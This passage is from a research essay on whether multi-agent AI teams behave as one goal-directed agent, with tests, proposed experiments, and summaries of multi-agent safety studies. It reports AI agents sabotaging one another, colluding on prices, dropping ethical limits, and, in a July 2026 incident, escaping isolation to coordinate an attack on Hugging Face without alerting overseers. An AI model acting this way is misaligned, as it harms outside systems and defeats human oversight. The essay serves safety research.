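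A single agent that maximized reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this match holds for every such change to the states or rewards, so the actor and critic together count as one agent whose goal is the reward. But the critic has to learn the new rewards first. If training had stopped before the swap, the actor would have kept choosing action 1. The result therefore applies only while the pair is still learning and doesn't cover the fixed policy left after training.

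The definition must also exclude trivial goals, because any system maximizes a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require a *non-trivial* agent to change its policy in response to at least one change in its circumstances. A bottle cap fails this requirement. A group also fails it if each member follows the same policy whatever happens to the rest of the system. The result for groups assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information the members respond to and contains only changes that are possible in the detailed model.

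The test does not necessarily rule out teams with frozen weights, because a language model with frozen weights can still read that its metric has changed and act differently. Researchers could describe this as a new policy or as the old policy receiving new input, and the test's result may depend on which description they choose.

Agents can share a reward and still fail the test. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each earns 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for each. Two separate agents that respond optimally to each other can also settle on 0 and 0, like the agents stuck in the climbing game, so predicting their behavior as if they were one agent can give the wrong answer. The prediction becomes correct if each agent chooses assuming that its partner will adapt to its choice. Whether two agents with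 the same goal count as one therefore depends on how they reason about each other.

### Countries as voters' agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also applied the test to a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but the world's total pollution harms them. Each country sets its pollution level by vote. The interventions made individual citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how to convert the citizens' new preferences into a preference for each country, and 500 further interventions tested its predictions. The prediction errors are totals for all five countries.

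| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error when predicting no response | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule uses payments to give citizens a reason to be honest, then picks the level that maximizes their total utility. That total has the same mathematical form as the utility function the researchers assumed for a country, so the good result mainly confirms that the method works. The median vote is more interesting because no step in the procedure maximizes a utility function for the country. Under the third rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. Every decision is rational, but the country has no stable preference for the model to capture, and some of the error comes from the random choice of citizen.

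The successes are weaker evidence than they look, because after each intervention the network could give every country a new preference based on the changes in all five. With that flexibility, it could reproduce almost any pattern of pollution levels that depends predictably on the citizens' preferences, whether or not the countries behave like agents. A stricter test would estimate a country's preference from some interventions, hold it fixed, and predict the response to others.

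### Measuring goal-directedness

An earlier causal test could find an agent in one version of a model and none in an equivalent version, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out. Their alternative gives a score instead of a yes or no. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. When the agent sees the full state, the score is

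MEG = max E[Σₜ (log π_β(dₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n))], over all β,

where sₜ is the state at step t, dₜ is the action and n is the number of actions available. MEG stands for *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. The policy π_β is a model of an agent that pursues the goal with skill β. It acts randomly when β is zero and approaches optimal play as β grows. At each level of skill, it is the most random policy that achieves the same expected score, which keeps extra assumptions out of the prediction.

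In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and MEG is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, MEG is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's location would predict its behaviour just as well.

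One can apply the measure to a team by treating the joint action as a single decision. The game where two agents each choose 0 or 1 has four joint actions, so the maximum score is 1.39.

| What the team always does | MEG of each agent, with its partner's choice fixed | MEG of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1, for a reward of 2 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Both choose 0, for a reward of 1 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

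In both cases, each agent looks perfectly goal-directed on its own, so measuring the agents one at a time would not distinguish the two cases. But a team stuck at the worse result scores almost zero, because the shared reward barely helps predict what the team does.

The measure is harder to apply when the members have different information. In the CHSH game, the best agents without communication always choose 0. If π_β can see both agents' bits, this optimal team scores only 0.13, because its members can't do what a central controller would. If π_β has the same limits as the agents, the team scores at least 1.04 out of 1.39. The second score is fairer, but it also shows that a team can rate as highly goal-directed even though neither agent responds to anything. MacDermott and colleagues provide algorithms only for problems where the agent sees the full state, and tested them on one agent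 in a small simulated world.

The score also depends on which goals researchers consider. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does, so researchers should define candidate goals by results instead of actions. Policies get low scores for easy goals because many policies achieve them by accident. In one experiment, widening the target from one square to three reduced an optimal agent's score from 37.8 to 16.8.

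The paper also shows that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate result, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final outcome. This matters for power-seeking because a team that scores highly for acquiring computers may be acquiring them only for its task. The measure covers only the situations in which researchers observe the system, so it may not predict what the team would do in others.

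Examining a system's internal activity could help with these problems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a single agent in altered grid worlds and decodes its position, the location of its goal and its planned moves from its internal activity. A similar analysis of a team might show whether all its members represent the same goal.

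### Coordination beyond the sum of the parts

Some groups have patterns that can't be seen in any one member. For example, if a staircase light has a switch on each of two floors, the position of one switch doesn't show whether the light is on, but the two positions together do. Information theorists call this *synergy* and measure it with *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y.

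Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many players there are. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents have to guess differently from one another to reach a total such as 123.

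Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the Plain condition, agents received only the instructions for the game. In the Persona condition, each also received a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The ToM ("theory of mind") condition added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement it.

One of the tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

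where Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's error predicts the next error better than the members' separate contributions do when added up. A second test looks for synergy between pairs of agents, and a third measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error. To rule out chance, Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data.

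| Measure | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information from three agents about the next error, after corrections | About zero | About zero | Clearly positive |
| Extra information from the third agent | Slightly positive | About zero | About zero |

Riedl concludes that the ToM prompt turned collections of agents into integrated groups with a common direction. The agents in those groups differed more consistently from one another, and their joint behaviour gave more information about the group's next error. But their overall success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. Synergy alone did not predict success either. It helped only in groups that also had high *redundancy*, meaning that their members' behaviour carried a lot of overlapping information.

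The method is also too imprecise to classify a single team. Only about 3.5% of groups had a significantly positive S, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the evidence for a positive S was very strong when Riedl combined all the groups. Some results also depended on technical choices. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two in the analysis of pairs, ToM was the only condition to pass with one correction for shared trends and the only one to fail with another.

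Results varied across four other models. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B solved the game at most 14% of the time, while groups of the larger models solved it 51% to 75% of the time. Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning in circles about the other players until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if this happened.

Even strong evidence of coordination would not show that a group has a goal. The staircase switches have synergy but no goal. Plain groups had plenty of synergy but little useful coordination, and groups that fail this game often swing between too high and too low. A team can also pursue a goal well without any synergy. If every agent correctly does the same thing in every round, the actions never vary, so they carry no information. To identify a goal, researchers would have to change what counts as success and see whether the group's coordination changes to match. Riedl's experiments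 varied the prompts but kept the same goal.

### Whether the group's choices are consistent

Economists have a test that needs only a record of choices. If a buyer picks bundle x when y was affordable, the choice reveals that x is at least as good as y. If y was cheaper, x must be strictly better, because the buyer could have had y and some money left over. The choices satisfy the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) if these comparisons never form a loop that includes a strict preference.

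Suppose a team has $10 to spend on computing hours and human reviews. When an hour costs $1 and a review costs $2, it buys two hours and four reviews. When the prices are reversed, it buys four hours and two reviews. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $8, so the team's choices imply that it prefers each bundle to the other. No buyer who always prefers more to less and has a consistent ranking of bundles would make both choices.

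Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP could have come from a buyer maximizing a utility function that rises with the amount of each good. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that the requirement that utility rises is essential. Without it, any set of purchases could have come from a buyer who was indifferent to everything. Trivial goals create the same problem in the causal test.

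A group can fail even if every member is consistent. Suppose three members vote between pairs of options, with these preferences:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose a group of three votes on pairs of options, and A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. No single agent with stable preferences would choose this way, because no ranking of the three options fits these results. If the group held A, it would pay a small fee to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back. Members with identical rankings could never produce such a cycle, so a cycle in a jointly trained team's votes would be good evidence that its members had learned different aims or were choosing inconsistently themselves.

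Real households have failed related tests. *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) analysed surveys of household spending in Canada. If a household acts as a single decision-maker, the effect of the price of wine on its purchases of clothes should equal the effect of the price of clothes on its purchases of wine, after adjusting for lost purchasing power. The data contradicted this condition for two-person households but not for people living alone. They also contradicted *income pooling*, the prediction that spending depends on a household's total income and not on who receives it. *Income and Outcomes* (Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues, 1994) had already found that the amount Canadian couples spent on each partner depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes.

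The Canadian couples did fit a *collective* model, in which partners have their own preferences but waste no opportunity to make one of them better off at no cost to the other. A couple like this acts as if it maximizes

μU₁ + (1 − μ)U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the partners' utilities and μ is the first partner's influence. If μ changes with the partners' incomes, the couple can be efficient without behaving like one person. In a team whose members all pursue the same score, U₁ and U₂ are equal, so μ makes no difference. If the members have learned different stand-ins for the score, moving a budget from one to another could change what the team buys.

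Passing GARP proves much less than failing it does. A program that always spends half its money on each good passes, because its purchases happen to maximize the product of the two quantities. A random buyer may also pass if researchers observe only a few choices.

### An experiment on a trained team

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to trained teams and to groups of language models, but they report no such experiment. A combined test could use the programming team described earlier, whose planner, coder and tester train together on hidden tests. Researchers would need several such teams, because training runs can produce different habits, and three kinds of control:

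- teams whose members trained separately, each on a score for its own job
- teams made of copies of one agent that trained alone on the whole task
- teams that use the original model without this training

All the teams should start from the same model and use the same tools, and the trained ones should have similar amounts of training. Researchers would then freeze the weights and make four changes.

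1. **Change the metric.** The team learns that its score now also depends on how fast its programs run. The weight on speed varies between episodes, and sometimes only the planner hears about it. Researchers estimate the team's goal from half of the weights, then use it to predict the team's behaviour under the rest. They compare these predictions with those of a model in which each member has its own goal.
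2. **Swap members.** A tester from another team replaces the original, and the new team works together long enough to recover from early misunderstandings. Some replacements come from teams trained on the same metric and others from teams trained on a different one.
3. **Offer resources.** The team can claim extra computing time or access to new systems at a small cost to its score. Some of these resources would help with the present task, some would help only with a later task that the team knows about, and some would help with neither.
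4. **Vary prices and budgets.** The team buys computing hours and reviews at different prices, which tests GARP. Researchers also move the same total budget from one member to another, which tests income pooling.

| Change | If the team acts as one agent pursuing its current score | If members follow routines or separate aims |
|---|---|---|
| New weight on speed | The planner passes on the news and every role adjusts | Only informed members adjust, or nobody does |
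| New tester trained on the same metric | The team recovers after some failures | The failures continue, or members work against each other |
| Resource that helps now or later | The team claims it and saves it if necessary | The team claims it only if training rewarded something similar |
| Resource that never helps | The team leaves it | The team may claim it out of habit |
| Budget moves between members | Purchases stay about the same | Purchases depend on who holds the budget |

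The controls are needed because the claim is that joint training *makes* the team one agent. Suppose the one-agent model reduces prediction errors by 90% for jointly trained teams and 88% for separately trained ones. Both kinds of team would behave much like one agent, but joint training would explain little of that behavior. The cause might be the original model's ability to follow instructions. The claim would have strong support if the jointly trained teams repeatedly matched the middle column and the controls did not.

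If a team ignores the new metric, researchers should first check that each member understood the announcement by asking them to restate it. Even if they all understood it, the team might be one agent that still pursues the old metric. To check, researchers could disable the team's usual way of passing tests and see whether it looks for another. If the team neither adopted the new metric nor found new ways to achieve the old one, although its members could do both when told to, that would be good evidence that the team is not a single optimizer.

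The resource offers test power-seeking more directly, but the results are easy to misread. An ideal optimizer of the score has no reason to give anything up for a resource that will never improve it. A team that kept claiming useless resources would be worrying, but its behavior would contradict the assumption that it is near-optimal for its metric. The team might have a general drive for resources, or just a habit from training, like the one Avalon-M1's CEO may have learned from the penalty for unfilled places. Offering unfamiliar kinds of resource would help distinguish these explanations, since a habit is less likely to extend to them.

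A team could match the middle column because each member pursues the score, or because the search for good options is spread across the team. To tell these apart, researchers could give one member all the information the team had and let it decide alone. If any member would make the team's choice alone, examining individual members may be enough to find the team's goal. If only the whole team makes that choice, safety tests on single members could miss the goal.

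## Agent groups that were never trained together

The most direct way to find out whether joint training makes a team act as one agent would be an experiment with separately trained controls. Until someone runs it, the best substitute is a group assembled from existing models with no known joint training. If such groups also act with one purpose, something other than joint training can cause this, but if they don't, joint training may be what makes a team act as one agent.

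The comparison is imperfect because developers publish little about how they train models to work in groups. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) notes that public information covers only "subagent training", in which agents learn to work under an orchestrator. Anderson thinks Anthropic, like OpenAI, probably does this.

### AI consultancies and software teams

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with "AI organizations" built on the same underlying model. Members of an organization have different roles, exchange messages and work towards a common goal. All 12 tasks created some tension between business success and ethical behaviour.

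Ten of the tasks asked a consultancy for a business proposal. Each was based on a case a US federal agency had pursued, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the team, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent had instructions to simulate a discussion among the same roles, so role-playing alone should not explain any difference. Each system attempted each task 15 times. A language model scored the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics criteria came from Anthropic's constitution, the published principles it trains its Claude models to follow.

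In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coders wrote software, with 50 attempts per task. One program recommended news articles, and false stories tended to attract more views. The other program decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The ethics scores depended on how much misinformation the news program recommended and how many sepsis cases the hospital program missed.

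The table gives the organizations' average score minus the single agents' score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Business, Claude Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, organizations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two settings but stayed the same in the third. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format. So grouping agents does not always have this effect.

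Single agents sometimes refused a consultancy task, which earned them a perfect ethics score. These refusals explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap between single agents and organizations for Opus 4.1. Excluding them reduces the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, which is still 1.59 standard deviations. Human raters also judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They gave the single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and the organizations 0.38, a difference of 0.87 standard deviations.

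In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers included low-income households and minority communities that often extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and suggested fairer products, scoring 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. An organization of agents proposed targeting poor neighbourhoods and preparing records to defend the plan to regulators, scoring 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

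Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how organizations divide tasks. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did not. Any limit that the manager left out of a sub-task tended to disappear. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational words. Of the 50 organizations, 37 relied on the predictions alone.

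Members also failed to correct one another. In the consultancies, agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent that had built a balanced recommender approved another agent's plan to maximize misinformation and did not point out the conflict. Simple review procedures did not close the gap, and the gap did not depend strongly on how Shen and colleagues structured the organization.

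The client supplied the business goal, and the ethical limits were lost as work passed between agents. This can happen without the group having a goal of its own. The agents resemble the kind of team whose members pursue local stand-ins, such as a complete projection or approved code.

Someone who saw only the proposals might still predict them well by treating the organization as one agent that cares more about profit than its members do. Anderson mentions a similar interpretation, in which a group is an agent less aligned than its members. One could test this by writing the ethical limits into every sub-task. The proposals should become more ethical if the organization had merely lost track of the limits, but if it preferred profit as a group, it should look for ways around them.

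Objections got lost in these organizations without any known team training, so something other than a shared reward may explain why Avalon-M1's agents reported fewer problems to humans as training went on.

### Copies that cooperate and copies that fight

In experiments from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), whether copies of one model cooperated or fought depended largely on their instructions. In one experiment, three copies were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They could not all succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another.

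Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours each per model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had taken control by force.

This is good evidence that shared weights do not by themselves give copies a shared goal. A single controller with three incompatible orders might pick one or ask for clarification, but it would have no reason to fight itself. The truces, however, show that copies with different goals can still reach a common plan by bargaining. In several episodes, Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see which language performed best, and in one of these the losers gave up their assignments. The winner had looked for rules that seemed neutral but favoured its language.

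Copies with compatible instructions could work together from the start. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had no known joint training, but they built tools and divided the work by specializing in different kinds of flaw. A group of Mythos Preview copies found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that searched separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's finds were outside the code that Anthropic had assigned to the separate agents. Within that code, the group and the separate agents found about the same number of flaws per token, so dividing the work brought no clear gain in efficiency.

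In a pricing game, a group came closer to behaving like one agent. Three to eight copies bought goods at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Sellers in such a market can usually gain by slightly undercutting each other, which pushes prices down towards cost, whereas a single owner of all the shops would keep prices high. With a private channel, the copies agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. So a group can act like a single seller without a team reward.

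Copies can also behave alike without working as a single optimizer. In a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Anthropic's agents could talk to one another, yet they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their total reward. A single controller trying to maximize that total would have avoided this.

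Groups were often bad at pooling information too. Anthropic gave groups of four agents shared facts that pointed to the wrong choice, and gave individual members private facts that pointed to the right one. The groups discussed each decision before making it. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, while groups of Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time. In Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, free communication lets a team match a single agent that has all the information, but these groups often did not use their discussions well.

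### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 of the agents that joined. It found that 97 were seeking information about how the evaluation would be scored, while 21 mentioned helping their peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. METR had little time to check these classifications.

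Some agents risked or gave up their own runs to help others, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. But several of them believed they had little chance of passing anyway, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a few agents considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

The group was not fully unified. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that divided their work and followed one another's directions, but also some that got in each other's way or refused to take part. The group was also far from optimal, since its members misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and the attack did not improve their results.

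METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI believes that the unauthorized communication developed from training agents to work together with an approved tool. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that agents had occasionally improvised their own channels during training, and that training had reinforced this. The incident is therefore not a clear example of agents that were never trained together. But the approved tool was for small groups working on the same task, and OpenAI does not describe any training that selected a joint policy for a thousand agents with different tasks.

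### Why the agents worked together

Shared identity is one possible explanation. The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", and *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that this identity may have spread through their messages. An agent might infer what it is from how other agents treat it and what they do, especially if they are copies of the same model. Once it sees itself as part of the swarm, its own messages may lead others to see themselves that way too. The fights between Claude copies are evidence against any simple version of this explanation in which shared weights alone produce a shared identity. They are weaker evidence against an identity that spreads through conversation, because those copies began without knowing about one another.

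Agents could also imitate their peers without seeing themselves as part of a group. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that, of 533 agents already active on the shared message board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those on it may have been unusually easy to persuade.

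Training to work under an orchestrator may have made the agents too willing to obey one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code, then ran it after another agent told it to. If subagent training caused this obedience, joint training did help unify the group, but by teaching its members to obey rather than giving them a shared goal.

Overlapping interests could produce cooperation without any of these tendencies. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* considers agents with different goals that do not conflict. If Gᵢ is the set of sub-goals that would help agent i, the sub-goals that would help every member are

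G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ G_N,

meaning those that appear in all N sets. Each new member can only shrink this set, so whatever remains in a large and varied group must be useful for many purposes. For example, suppose a specialized tool has a 30% chance of helping any given agent, while extra computing power has a 95% chance. If these chances are independent, the tool would help all ten members of a group about six times in a million, and computing power would help all ten about 60% of the time. With a hundred members, even computing power would help everyone less than 1% of the time. The essay therefore also allows for large coalitions that leave some agents out.

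Ordinary instrumental convergence is supposed to grow stronger as an agent becomes more rational or ambitious, but in the essay's version it grows stronger as a group becomes larger and more varied. The group should especially favour better communication and resources its members can share freely, such as login credentials, over money, which they would have to divide. The argument assumes that working together brings disproportionate benefits, and its author suspects that one version is trivial and another false. If some version in between is right, a group could seek power without being a single optimizer and without any member having an unusual desire for power.

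The incident partly fits this explanation. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. But their goals were not very diverse, because most had the same problem with the same evaluation. A simple common interest might explain their cooperation just as well.

Anderson expects groups to become more ambitious than their members for a different reason. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they have more reason to recruit others. The incident gives this mixed support. The agents mostly looked for help after getting stuck, but the group's aim remained to pass its evaluation.

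The incident doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the agents were mostly copies of one model, could see what their peers were doing and faced similar obstacles. Alongside the tests of collective agency, researchers could vary these factors separately by replacing some copies with another company's model, hiding what most peers are doing, or assigning goals with no useful sub-goals in common. If agents helped only copies of themselves, shared identity or similar reasoning would be the likelier cause. If they helped whenever they saw others doing so, imitation would be more likely. If they stopped helping once their goals no longer overlapped, ordinary incentives would be enough to explain the cooperation.
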